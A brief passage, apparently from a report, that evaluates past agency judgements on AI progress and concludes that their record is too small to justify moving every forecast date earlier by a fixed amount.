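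Seven of the nine judgements in the table were right or probably right, but most of those were safe statements about the direction of change. The agencies did worse at predicting how far AI would get by a given date. Only the remarks about China's lag concern foreign developers' progress, and none comes from a published assessment with a probability and a deadline. The public record is a reason to ask whether a new forecast underestimates the pace of progress, but it is far too small to justify making every predicted date earlier by a fixed amount.
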